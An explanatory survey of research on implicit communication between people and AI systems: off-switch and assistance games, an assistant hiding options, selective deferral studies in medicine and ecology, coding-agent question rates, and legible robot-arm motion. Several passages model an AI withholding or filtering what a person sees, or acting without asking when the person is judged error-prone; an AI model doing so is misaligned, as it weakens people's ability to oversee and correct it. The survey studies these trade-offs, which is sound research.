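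The simulated person in the example understands both documents perfectly and makes more errors with the full page only because it shows that some choices matter little. Emmons and colleagues instead explain the example by saying that the full page is more complicated and easier to misinterpret, but the calculation doesn't take the page's length into account. A real person might well be careless about such choices, but that is a different problem from getting lost in a long manual.

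The economic model in *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) does include the effort of taking in information. A teacher wants a student to do well on an exam. The correct answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can give any number from −1 to 1 and loses the square of the error. For the effort of learning, the student also loses κ times the squared distance between their beliefs before and after. The teacher cares only about the score.

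Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind and κ is 0.6. If the teacher labels every question correctly, the student takes a shortcut and learns only whether a question leans true or false, with the uncertain ones split between the two groups. The student then answers 2/3 or −2/3, and the average squared error is 0.22. If the teacher instead labels about 7 of the true questions and 7 of the false ones as uncertain, the shortcut becomes less accurate and the student finds it worthwhile to learn all three labels. The average squared error falls to about 0.05, even though 14 labels are wrong.

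In this model, a teacher gains nothing by withholding information when there are only two possible states. With more than two, the student must choose which distinctions to learn, and the teacher can influence that choice by removing detail. The person in the flag example doesn't make this choice, because they take in whatever the assistant shows them.

### What an explicit channel removes

If the assistant can send messages to the person, it no longer needs to hide software versions. Emmons and colleagues prove that any game that allows such messages has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant takes no interfering actions and the person observes naively. In the proof, the assistant reports everything it observes at every step. The person can then work out what the assistant would have hidden and disregard it. In the CUDA example, the assistant would show the full list and say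 which versions are compatible.

This channel doesn't help in the node example, where the person has information the assistant lacks and has to be able to send messages to the assistant. With channels in both directions, at least one optimal pair combines a person who observes and acts naively with an assistant that interferes at neither level. But no channel removes the reason to show the summary in the flag example, because neither party has private information to report.

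The theorems assume that messages take no time or effort, that the channel can carry everything the sender observes, and that the receiver understands it. Emmons and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold, because reading messages takes a person time and effort, and people and AI systems sometimes fail to understand each other. They therefore expect interference to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text messages. They also argue that channels can make the game easier to solve. If the parties share all their private information, the game becomes an ordinary POMDP. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete and probably much easier than solving a Dec-POMDP.

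A message is also of little use if the receiver doesn't treat it as evidence. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that can ask its operator for oversight before it takes an item from a shelf. The retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse, which only the robot can detect. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a collapse, so the retrieval looks worth 49 on average. If the operator learns nothing from the request, they will let the robot continue. The robot expects this, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If both understand a request to mean that the shelf is unsafe, the operator stops the robot.

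### Choosing among five products

To study how much an assistant should hide, Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees only the first number, and the assistant sees the second number for some of the products. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the person chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the numbers they can see. Hiding a product signals to the person that it is probably poor, but keeps them from using what they know about it.

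The assistant's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any number it hasn't seen as 0.5. Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average reward in each setting. For people who always choose the visible product with the highest first number, and for people who choose at random, we can calculate the averages exactly:

| Products hidden | Best visible choice, assistant knows none | Best visible choice, assistant knows two | Best visible choice, assistant knows all five | Random choice, assistant knows two |
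|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.352 | 1.383 | 1.052 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.333 | 1.417 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.292 | 1.417 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.208 | 1.333 | 1.208 |

An assistant with no private information should hide nothing. One that knows two of the five second numbers should hide one product from a careful person, but four from a person who chooses at random, in effect making the choice itself. One that knows all five should hide two or three from a careful person. The simulations also show that the assistant should hide more when it knows more and when the person is less reliable.

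Hiding products is a crude way to communicate. If the assistant could tell a careful person all five second numbers, the average value would be 1.477. Compared with hiding nothing, hiding two or three products gains a little under 60 percent as much as telling the person all five numbers would.

The simulation cannot show how real people would respond. The simulated person never wonders why a product is missing, looks for it elsewhere, or stops trusting the assistant. The simulated person's errors follow a formula. Emmons and colleagues list other models of human choice and tests with human participants as future work.

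The closest evidence from real people concerns systems that narrow a person's choices without hiding anything. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they put out a spreading wildfire one tile at a time. An AI scored the burning tiles, and players could select only those that scored close enough to the best one. The other tiles were faded but still visible, so the benefit did not depend on hiding them, at least in this one simple game. With the best cutoff, players did about 30 percent better than players without help and 2.3 percent better than the AI alone. That cutoff left players some choice but not much, as in the simulation when the assistant knows a lot.

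Narrowing can also have drawbacks that the simulation leaves out. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 people to rescue simulated drones by choosing among six actions. The system let them choose from all six, four, two or only one. When only one was available, it was always correct, so accuracy rose. But people with one option felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with more options, and these differences grew over the ten rounds. The shared reward in the simulation is only the value of the chosen product, so an assistant that maximizes it would ignore such effects.

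## What does an AI reveal by asking instead of acting?

An assistant considering an action can carry it out at once or ask the person first. If it asks only in certain situations, its asking gives the person evidence about what it has observed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a simple model of this choice to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off.

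The robot in this game has three options. It can act, which is worth U to the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximize the person's payoff, but only the person knows U.

Suppose U, the action's value to the person, is 6 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot asks first, a rational person allows the action only when U is 6, so asking is worth 3.6 on average. The gain of 1.6 is the average harm that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is rational, asking is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and that it is strictly better when the action could turn out either good or bad.

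The result depends on how well the person chooses. In this example, if the person chooses wrongly more than about 31 percent of the time, the robot does better by acting at once. A robot that already knew U would have no reason to ask anyone who ever made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

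In this game, information passes from the person to the robot. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also treats the person as the sender. The person learns nothing from being asked, because the robot has no private information and its choice to ask doesn't depend on U.

### Asking about only some of the code

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the AI observe things that the person doesn't. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files, and only the person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The AI gets code for the job and checks whether it is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The AI can run the code, ask whether to run it, or drop it, but it can't tell the person the code's type.

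All four combinations are equally likely, and dropping the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer with version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

If the AI always asks, the person decides without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, the average is 2, so the person approves. The expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

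The AI does better if it runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies.

The gain comes entirely from the legacy code. When the AI asks about that code, the person refuses it on version 1.0, where it would work, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking is therefore worth −0.5 on average, compared with 1 for running the code at once.

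Under the better policy, someone who knows how the AI behaves can infer from its question that the code is modern. This changes how much they expect to gain or lose by running it, but it doesn't change their choice:

| Operating system | Expected value if the AI always asks | Expected value if it asks only about modern code | Choice in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1 | −5 | Refuse |
| 2.0 | +2 | +5 | Approve |

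Garber and colleagues describe asking as implicit communication that can give the person one bit of information. In this example, though, the question is a cue rather than a signal, because the AI asks about modern code to use the person's knowledge of the operating system and would still ask if the person drew no conclusion from the question.

### When being asked changes the answer

Another of their examples, with a story added here, shows a question that does affect the person's decision. An AI has to run a job on server 1 or server 2, and only the AI knows which one the job will use. One of the servers will shut down for maintenance, and only the person knows which. Running the job is worth 2 if it uses the server that stays up and −1 if it uses the one that shuts down. All four combinations are equally likely.

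Without further information, the person thinks the job has an even chance of success. Running the job is worth 0.5 on average, so they approve it regardless of which server is about to shut down.

Now suppose the AI runs jobs on server 1 immediately and asks only about jobs on server 2. A person who knows that server 2 is about to shut down can infer from the question that the job would fail, so they refuse. If server 1 is shutting down instead, they approve. The expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

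The extra 0.25 depends on the person interpreting the question correctly. The reverse policy, in which the AI asks only about server 1, works equally well if the person expects it. But if the AI asks about server 2 while the person thinks a question means server 1, the expected payoff falls to zero, which is worse than if the person had ignored the question's meaning and approved every job.

### When one party knows everything the other knows

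Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI's observations add nothing to what the person already knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always asks. They also prove that if the person's observations add nothing to what the AI knows, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never asks. In both cases, the better-informed party can make the decision alone, even if that party doesn't know everything relevant.

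The original off-switch game is an example of the first case. A message channel can create either case. If the AI in the file-deletion example could say "legacy" or "modern", it could always ask, and the person would make the right decision every time, for an expected payoff of 2. If the person could instead report the operating system's version, the AI could make the same decisions without asking for approval.

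We might therefore expect an AI to ask more often as the person learns more. But this is not always true between the two extremes. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the file-deletion game, which has three versions of the operating system and two types of code. All six combinations are again equally likely:

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
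| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running unknown code has an average payoff of −0.75, so they refuse. If it is 2, they approve. The AI's best policy is to ask about both types of code, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

If the person can see the full version number, they refuse on 1.0 but approve on 1.1, where unknown code is worth 0.5 on average. These decisions are right for code B on both versions but wrong for code A. Asking about code B is now worth 2 on average instead of 1, while asking about code A is worth only 1/3 instead of 1. Running code A at once is worth 2/3, so the AI stops asking about it. The expected payoff rises to 4/3.

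Giving the person better information therefore improves the result but halves the number of questions. With the full version number, the person and the AI can now run the code in every case except the one with a loss of 5. To do this, the AI has to take over the decision about code A.

An AI that knows less may also ask less often. In another example, an AI offers to fix bugs for a programmer, who is equally likely to be a novice or an expert. For a novice, the fix is worth 2, 3 or 4 when there are few, some or many bugs. For an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2. If the AI can tell all three amounts apart, it asks unless there are many bugs, and the expected payoff is 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it fixes the bugs without asking in either case and asks only when there are few. It then asks in one third of cases instead of two thirds, and the expected payoff falls to 5/3.

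Limits on messages can have a similar effect. In one game, Garber and colleagues let the person send the AI a single bit before it acts. The AI then asks in 40 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent when the person can send nothing. With the bit, some actions that the AI would have dropped without asking become worth considering.

More information or a larger set of messages never lowers the expected payoff when both parties use the best available policies, but either can raise or lower the number of questions the AI asks. A designer who wants an AI to leave more decisions to people therefore can't rely on giving them more information, and has to check how that information changes the AI's best policy. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

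### Costly questions and people who ignore them

The model assumes that the person and the AI have the same payoffs, that both know the rules of the game, that they interact only once, that asking carries no penalty, and that the person chooses rationally. Even with these assumptions, finding the best policies is NP-hard.

Garber and colleagues relax the assumption of full rationality by considering a person who decides as if the AI's question carried no information. The AI takes this into account when choosing its policy. The best policies are then easy to compute, and the AI can still ask less when the person knows more. In the example with code A and code B, the person makes the same choices whether or not they infer anything from being asked, so implicit communication can't explain why the AI asks less.

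A person who ignores what the AI's question reveals can also do worse with better information. In one case, an action is worth either 2 or −3, and only the AI can see which. A person who recognizes this case refuses, because the average is −0.5. A person who can't distinguish it from a safer case approves, and the AI can prevent the loss by asking only when the action is worth 2. In the full example, the less-informed person gets an expected payoff of 1/2, while the better-informed one gets 1/3. The AI could therefore benefit from limiting what the person sees, as with observation interference. A better-informed person who understood the question would also get 1/2.

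Tong extends the warehouse example, in which a robot knows that a shelf is about to collapse, by adding a penalty of 100 for each question. The robot isn't sure that the operator would want to prevent the loss of 840. If both understand a question to mean danger, asking is worthwhile when the probability that the operator would stop the robot is above 100/840, or about 12 percent. This threshold doesn't depend on how common unsafe shelves are, because the robot asks only after detecting one.

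An operator who ignores the question's meaning intervenes only if they already think the risk of collapse is above about 34 percent, slightly more than the 30 percent in the example.

Over many rounds, the robot can gain by asking even if its first question prevents nothing. Tong considers an operator who doesn't react to a question in the current round but learns from it before the next. The first question carries a penalty of 100 and the robot still retrieves the item, but from then on the operator knows about the danger and can stop the robot. This question is a signal in the full sense because its only benefit is what the operator learns. If each round counts for 90 percent as much as the previous one, this policy beats never asking when the probability that the operator would want to stop the robot is above about 13 percent.

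The operator could also learn from accidents. In Tong's example, 90 percent of retrievals from an unsafe shelf visibly cause a dropped item or a collapse, while retrievals from a sound shelf never do. Tong doesn't determine whether signaling is better than waiting for the operator to learn this way.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) also extends the off-switch game to many rounds. The AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. In this game, the AI's reason to accept oversight comes from learned rewards rather than uncertainty about what the person wants.

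### Telling people that an AI has deferred

Experiments on selective prediction provide some evidence of how people react to being asked. In selective prediction, a classifier handles the cases it is likely to get right and leaves the others to a person. Designers often estimate how well such a team will perform by combining the classifier's answers with answers people gave when working alone. This assumes that people answer the same way when they know a classifier has deferred to them.

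Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with 198 people recruited online. The participants looked at photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and judged whether each one showed an animal. They did not know that a classifier had deferred on all 80 photographs. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the classifier had deferred, 20 with the classifier's prediction, and 20 with both.

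Participants were right 61.9 percent of the time when they saw only the note about deferral, compared with 58.4 percent when they saw no message. Showing the classifier's prediction reduced accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 percent, averaged over the photographs with and without the note. The researchers had chosen photographs on which the classifier was right half the time, and its wrong predictions lowered people's accuracy more than its right ones raised it.

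The sample contained equal numbers of photographs with and without animals, so participants could learn from the note only that the photograph was difficult for the classifier, not which answer was right. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people concentrate harder, and recommend recording response times to test this. They also doubt that the result would hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise, although two experts who took the test also did better with the note.

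A later study in medicine found a less favorable effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI predicted each condition separately, so it could withhold one prediction while showing the others. When it withheld a prediction, clinicians instead saw the message "the model defers to you."

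For the conditions on which the AI's prediction was likely to be harmful, the results were:

| | No AI | AI shows its prediction | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The difference between 62 and 55 percent was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Clinicians also rated cases as more difficult when the AI deferred.

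Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. If so, they did this even though every clinician in this group had to confirm, before the first case with AI, that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition." Another possibility is that the visible predictions drew attention to the other conditions.

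Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, but by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference. All clinicians completed the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice may have affected the comparison between working alone and with AI.

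This experiment differed from the Serengeti experiment in its task, participants and form of deferral, so it wasn't a direct replication. Both are still evidence against the assumption that people ignore an AI's deferral. But they don't show people making the kind of inference that raises the payoff in the server example, where a question reveals which server the AI has observed. In the experiments, the deferral mainly revealed that the AI's answer was unreliable.

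### When coding agents stop to ask

Coding agents choose between acting and asking during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

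Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, where a turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops. When the agent stopped itself, the most common reasons were:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
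| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and this rose to more than 40 percent by about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions.

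A question can be more informative when the agent chooses to ask it than when the software's settings require it. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. These approval prompts appear whatever the agent has found, so they are no more informative than questions from an AI that always asks. When a user has turned off routine approvals, any remaining questions are more likely to be ones the agent chose to ask.

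Even then, counting questions doesn't show whether they are signals. Many of the recorded reasons for asking, such as missing credentials, involve something the agent needs from the user. An agent would ask for a password even if the user learned nothing else from the request. Coding agents also ask in words, so a user may respond to the question's content rather than to the agent's decision to ask. In the games of Garber and colleagues, the question has no content beyond the proposed action.

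To interpret a question correctly, the user also has to know when the agent would have continued without asking. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. Interruption and approval rates don't measure what users infer from a question, or whether they would have decided differently about the same action if the prompt had been routine. An experiment could test this by showing users the same proposed actions and randomly varying whether they learn that the agent itself chose to ask.

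## Can people read what an AI's movements tell them?

A coding agent asks questions in words, but a robot arm that shares control with a user usually just keeps moving, so its motion may be the user's only evidence of what the software has inferred. People already get this kind of evidence from one another's movements when they work together.

### How people signal through movement

A volleyball player may exaggerate a pass to the left so that a teammate recognizes it sooner. Someone carrying a table with a friend may push it slightly to show where to set it down. Psychologists call this sensorimotor communication. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) describes it as a trade-off. The exaggerated movement takes more effort than the most efficient one and may miss its target, but the partner recognizes the goal earlier. In the paper's model, a person chooses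 how much to exaggerate by weighing how far the movement departs from the most efficient one against the partner's chance of recognizing the goal. The same technique can mislead, as when a soccer player feints.

*Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions* (Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues, 2013) measured such movements in seven pairs of people over 96 trials. Each pair sat face to face, and each person had a bottle-shaped object, thin at the top and thick at the bottom. They earned money for grasping their objects at the same moment. In each trial, one person heard a tone that meant "top" or "bottom". The other heard only "same" or "opposite", and had to watch the first person's hand to know where to grasp.

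Participants raised their wrists higher on the way to the top, and kept them lower on the way to the bottom, when they were leading than when they were following. They did this although nobody had told them to signal, or even that one of them was leading. Leaders also varied their grip less and reached their top speed earlier, which left followers more time to react. On average, the two hands touched their objects about a tenth of a second apart.

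Pezzulo and colleagues found that their model fit these movements best when the amount of signaling changed along the way. Leaders may stop exaggerating because they see that the follower has understood, or because they need to be accurate near the end. The data don't show which explanation is right.

Comparing leaders with followers doesn't show how much extra time and effort a signal takes, because followers also change how they move. In *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2024) had 65 people press one of four keys, first alone and then to tell a partner which key it was. With a partner, participants moved more slowly, lifted their fingers higher and held the key down longer. In one task they held distant keys longer than near ones, apparently to convey distance.

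However, participants believed the partner could hear the keys but not see the movement, so part of the exaggeration, the extra height, could not have told the partner anything. Everyone also did the solo task first. Because the partner was fictitious, the experiment doesn't show whether a real partner would have understood.

Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Braun (2014), in *Sensorimotor interactions as signaling games*, had two players each control one dimension of a shared cursor. Only the sender knew how far away the target was, and larger signals lowered the sender's score. The sender also earned more when the receiver reached farther, so the players' incentives were not the same. The later article, *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions* (2015), reports that people signaled less when signals lowered their score more and when the receiver was less uncertain. Some pairs settled into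 not signaling at all.

The effort of signaling can matter to the partner too. In the experiments in *Sensorimotor communication fosters trust and generosity* (McEllin and Michael, 2022), participants put more trust in partners who made the effort to move informatively. A robot arm doesn't get tired, so it mainly loses time by signaling.

### Legible and predictable motion

In 2013, the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable robot motion from legible robot motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. People generally expect efficient motion, so the most predictable path is usually the shortest one. But an observer may not be able to tell from the shortest path which of two neighboring objects the robot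 is heading for.

Suppose the robot started at S and is now at Q. Dragan and colleagues modeled the observer's belief about a goal G as

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + C*(Q→G) − C*(S→G)])

Here C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, and C* is the lowest possible cost of getting from one point to another. The expression in square brackets is the extra cost of going through Q if G were the robot's goal. The larger this extra cost, the less likely it is that G is the goal.

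For example, let the cost be the length of the path in centimeters. A tissue box and a cup stand 60 cm in front of the arm, the tissues 5 cm to the left of the center line and the cup 5 cm to the right. The arm is going to the tissues, but the observer initially thinks both objects are equally likely targets. The arm can go straight there or bend outward through a point 30 cm ahead and 10 cm to the left.

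Halfway along the direct path, the arm has made no detour if it wants the tissues, and a detour of only 0.8 cm if it wants the cup. The odds on the tissues are e^0.8, or about 2.3 to 1. Halfway along the bent path, the detour is 1.8 cm for the tissues and 5.0 cm for the cup, so the odds are about 23 to 1. The observer's probability for the tissues develops as follows:

| Distance forward | Direct path | Bent path |
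|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 30 cm | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 45 cm | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The bent path is only 3 percent longer. Bending twice as far to the left would make the path 16 percent longer and raise the probability of the true goal at the halfway point only from 0.96 to 0.996, so a small, early detour gives most of the benefit. Dragan and colleagues scored a path's legibility by averaging the probability of the true goal along the path, weighting the early part more heavily.

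### An arm that shows which object it has inferred

*Legible Shared Autonomy* adapts legible motion to reveal the robot's best guess about what the user wants. At each moment, the software considers several directions and chooses the one with the highest value of

λ × log[π(a | inferred goal) / π(a | closest rival)] − remaining distance

where π(a | goal) is the probability that a user with that goal would make the movement a. The closest rival is whichever other goal makes the movement most likely. The weight λ determines how much progress the robot gives up to be clear, and at λ = 0 it simply takes the efficient path. Designers set λ by hand, whereas in an assistance game the value of a signal would follow from how the user's response changes the outcome.

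The robot's share of control depends on its confidence and on its distance from the inferred goal. The user's share is

w = 0.6 − 0.4 × c × p

where c rises from 0 when the robot's confidence is 60 percent to 1 when it is certain. The other factor, p, rises from 0 to 1 as the distance to the goal shrinks from 80 to 10 percent of the workspace's diagonal. If the robot is 90 percent confident and the distance is 45 percent of the diagonal, c is 0.75 and p is 0.5, so the user's share is 0.45. An unsure robot still contributes 40 percent of the command. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

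Twenty people tried the system in a simulation, steering a dot toward one of two objects that were only about 2 degrees apart as seen from the starting point. Each person completed five trials at each of three values of λ, with the same rule for sharing control. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and participants reported whether they thought the robot had understood their intention and which goal they thought it had inferred. They later rated one more trial at each value on scales from 1 to 10.

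| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

When the robot moved efficiently, people identified its guess barely more often than chance. Legible motion almost eliminated the errors, and nearly all of the improvement was already present at λ = 5. Some participants found the robot too assertive at λ = 10, which may be why the collaboration rating stopped rising. Average joystick input fell by 47 percent.

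Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, five times with λ = 0 and five times with λ = 1. The rating for intuitiveness rose from 5.08 to 8.25 and the rating for collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. Joystick input fell by 27 percent on average, but each trial took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, so the total input fell by roughly 18 percent.

Signaling took an extra 1.2 seconds. It benefits users if they push less because they recognize the right goal. But the researchers did not pause the real arm to ask users which goal they thought it had inferred, partly for safety. The drop in joystick input is consistent with users reading the motion and relaxing, but people may also push less when their input seems unlikely to change the arm's course.

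The simulation directly measured whether people understood the robot's guess, but almost only in cases where the guess was right. At λ = 10, people said the robot had understood them in 99 percent of trials, and they named its guess correctly in 99 percent. If people always named their own goal when they said the robot had understood them, it must have inferred the right goal in at least 98 percent of these trials. *Legible Shared Autonomy* acknowledges that it did not directly evaluate cases where the robot was confident but wrong, and that legible motion could make a wrong guess harder for the user to ignore.

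### Signaling through resistance

A robot can also show its guess by how readily it follows the user. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* describes an arm that responds differently to pushes in different directions. The software measures its confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest goals. Below a threshold, it adds damping, a drag that grows with speed. The drag is proportional to

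2 − d cos φ

where φ is the angle between the user's push and the direction the robot favors. The number d rises from 0 toward 2 as confidence approaches the threshold. Halfway there, d is 1, so the drag is three times as strong when the user steers directly away from the robot's guess as when they steer toward it. A user who finds the arm sluggish can infer that the robot expected something else.

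Above the threshold, the arm replaces the drag with stiffness, a spring-like pull toward the position set by the blended command. The pull is proportional to 2 + d cos φ, so it is now strongest when the user agrees with the robot. The value of d restarts from 0 at the threshold and grows toward 2 as the robot becomes certain. Just above the threshold, the arm therefore responds almost equally in all directions, even though the robot is more confident than it was just below.

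The same method can warn the user of a danger that only the software detects. In some positions, called singularities, a robot arm loses the ability to move in certain directions. As the arm approaches a singularity, the drag on movements toward it increases, and the spring helps steer the arm away when it gets very close.

Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, used a robot arm to pick up stationery from a desk. They used three control methods: direct control without assistance, ordinary shared autonomy, and shared autonomy with the added forces. In one scenario they kept the same goal, in another they switched goals, and in a third they went back and forth between goals. A sound signaled when to switch. Each person completed 36 trials, half with a game controller and half with a haptic device, which can push back against the hand.

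People finished tasks faster with the added forces than with either of the other methods. The forces also reduced disagreement, which the researchers measured by how far the user's commands pointed away from the robot's. Ordinary shared autonomy did not significantly reduce disagreement compared with direct control, and increased it when people went back and forth between goals. Participants also rated the new method higher on whether they could perceive and understand the robot's cues, and ten of the twelve preferred it.

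The scenarios with changing goals are a harder test than tasks where the robot correctly identifies the goal from the start, because the software's estimate of the goal lags behind the user's new intention. The method also worked with the game controller, so users could benefit from seeing how readily the arm responded, even without feeling a force in their hands.

But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of communication from those of physical help. The spring and the drag change how the arm moves, so they could speed up the task even for a user who learned nothing from them. They could also reduce disagreement by guiding the user's next push. The researchers asked people whether they understood the cues, but didn't test whether they could name the goal the robot had inferred. A stronger test would compare the system with one that gives the same physical help without revealing the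 inferred goal, though this is difficult when a single force gives both the help and the signal.

### Movement compared with words

Two people holding connected handles can settle a disagreement in a few seconds by pushing on them. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel, 2021) analyzed 17 pairs who had to decide which of two displays contained an unusual target. Each person first answered alone. If the two disagreed, they moved a shared cursor left or right while feeling each other's pushes, without speaking or seeing each other.

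They took 2.9 seconds on average to agree. Pairs who talked during a similar task in an earlier study took 13.9 seconds, although that figure comes from only five groups. When partners were about equally good at the task, the pair was more accurate than its better member, as talking pairs had been, but it did worse than that member when their abilities differed greatly.

People seem to have conveyed their confidence through timing and force. The person whose answer won pushed harder, with a peak force of 0.75 newtons compared with 0.43 for the other person. The first side that the cursor moved 5 percent of the way toward became the final choice 88.5 percent of the time. This lets people agree quickly, but it also gives an advantage to someone who is confident and wrong.

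The task is unusually well suited to signaling through movement, because the message is only "left" or "right" and a degree of confidence. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) studies a game in which the players have much more to tell each other. Two players take turns moving one token through a 9-by-9 maze to find a treasure. Each sees a different set of walls, which block only that player's moves, and only one of them sees the treasure.

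The researchers recruited 150 people to play five rounds with another person, an AI agent that could exchange messages, or a mute agent with the same planning software. For the talking agent, the language model GPT-3.5 gave each message one of nine labels, such as "left", "reject" or "inquiry". The planner simulated possible sequences of moves, chose the agent's next move and suggested one for the person. If the person replied that a wall was in the way, the planner recorded the wall.

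People reached the treasure in fewer turns with the talking agent than with the mute one in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant. They also took less time or about the same time in four rounds, even though they had to type. The exception was the last round, in which a long wall blocked the way to the treasure. Human pairs did much better in that round than people with either agent, probably because the detour required planning many moves ahead and the talking agent could discuss only one move at a time.

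Talking to the agent also took more messages than talking to another person. The agent sent 17.6 per round and received 9.2, while people playing together sent about 7.3 each. In a separate test on conversations between people, GPT-3.5 labeled 74 percent of the snippets correctly. It was an early language model, so a current one would probably misread fewer messages and could discuss longer plans.

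The experiment shows that words help in this game, but it doesn't compare them with signaling through moves, because the mute agent was not designed to signal. Its planner could learn about the other player's walls only from refused requests, so without messages it learned nothing about them. When a person moved up, the move showed that no wall blocked that way, but the agent did not use this evidence. An agent that interpreted the person's moves and chose some of its own to be informative might have closed part of the gap.

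Neither of the two robot-arm studies included an explicit channel, such as speech or a display, so they cannot show that movement is the better choice. An arm that said "tissues" could convey its guess in about half a second without leaving the shortest path, whereas legible motion added 1.2 seconds. But motion can show a changing guess continuously, and it doesn't require names for the objects, which helps when they are two identical boxes. *Legible Shared Autonomy* argues that displays divide the user's attention, but this objection applies less to a short spoken word.

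### Beyond two known goals

Whether a motion is legible depends on which goals the observer considers possible. Suppose a phone lies 10 cm to the left of the tissues in the earlier example, and the observer considers all three objects equally likely. Halfway along the bent path, the observer gives the phone a 0.83 probability of being the goal and the tissues only 0.16. On the direct path, the tissues would have a probability of 0.52, so the detour that made the goal clear with two objects is now worse than no detour.

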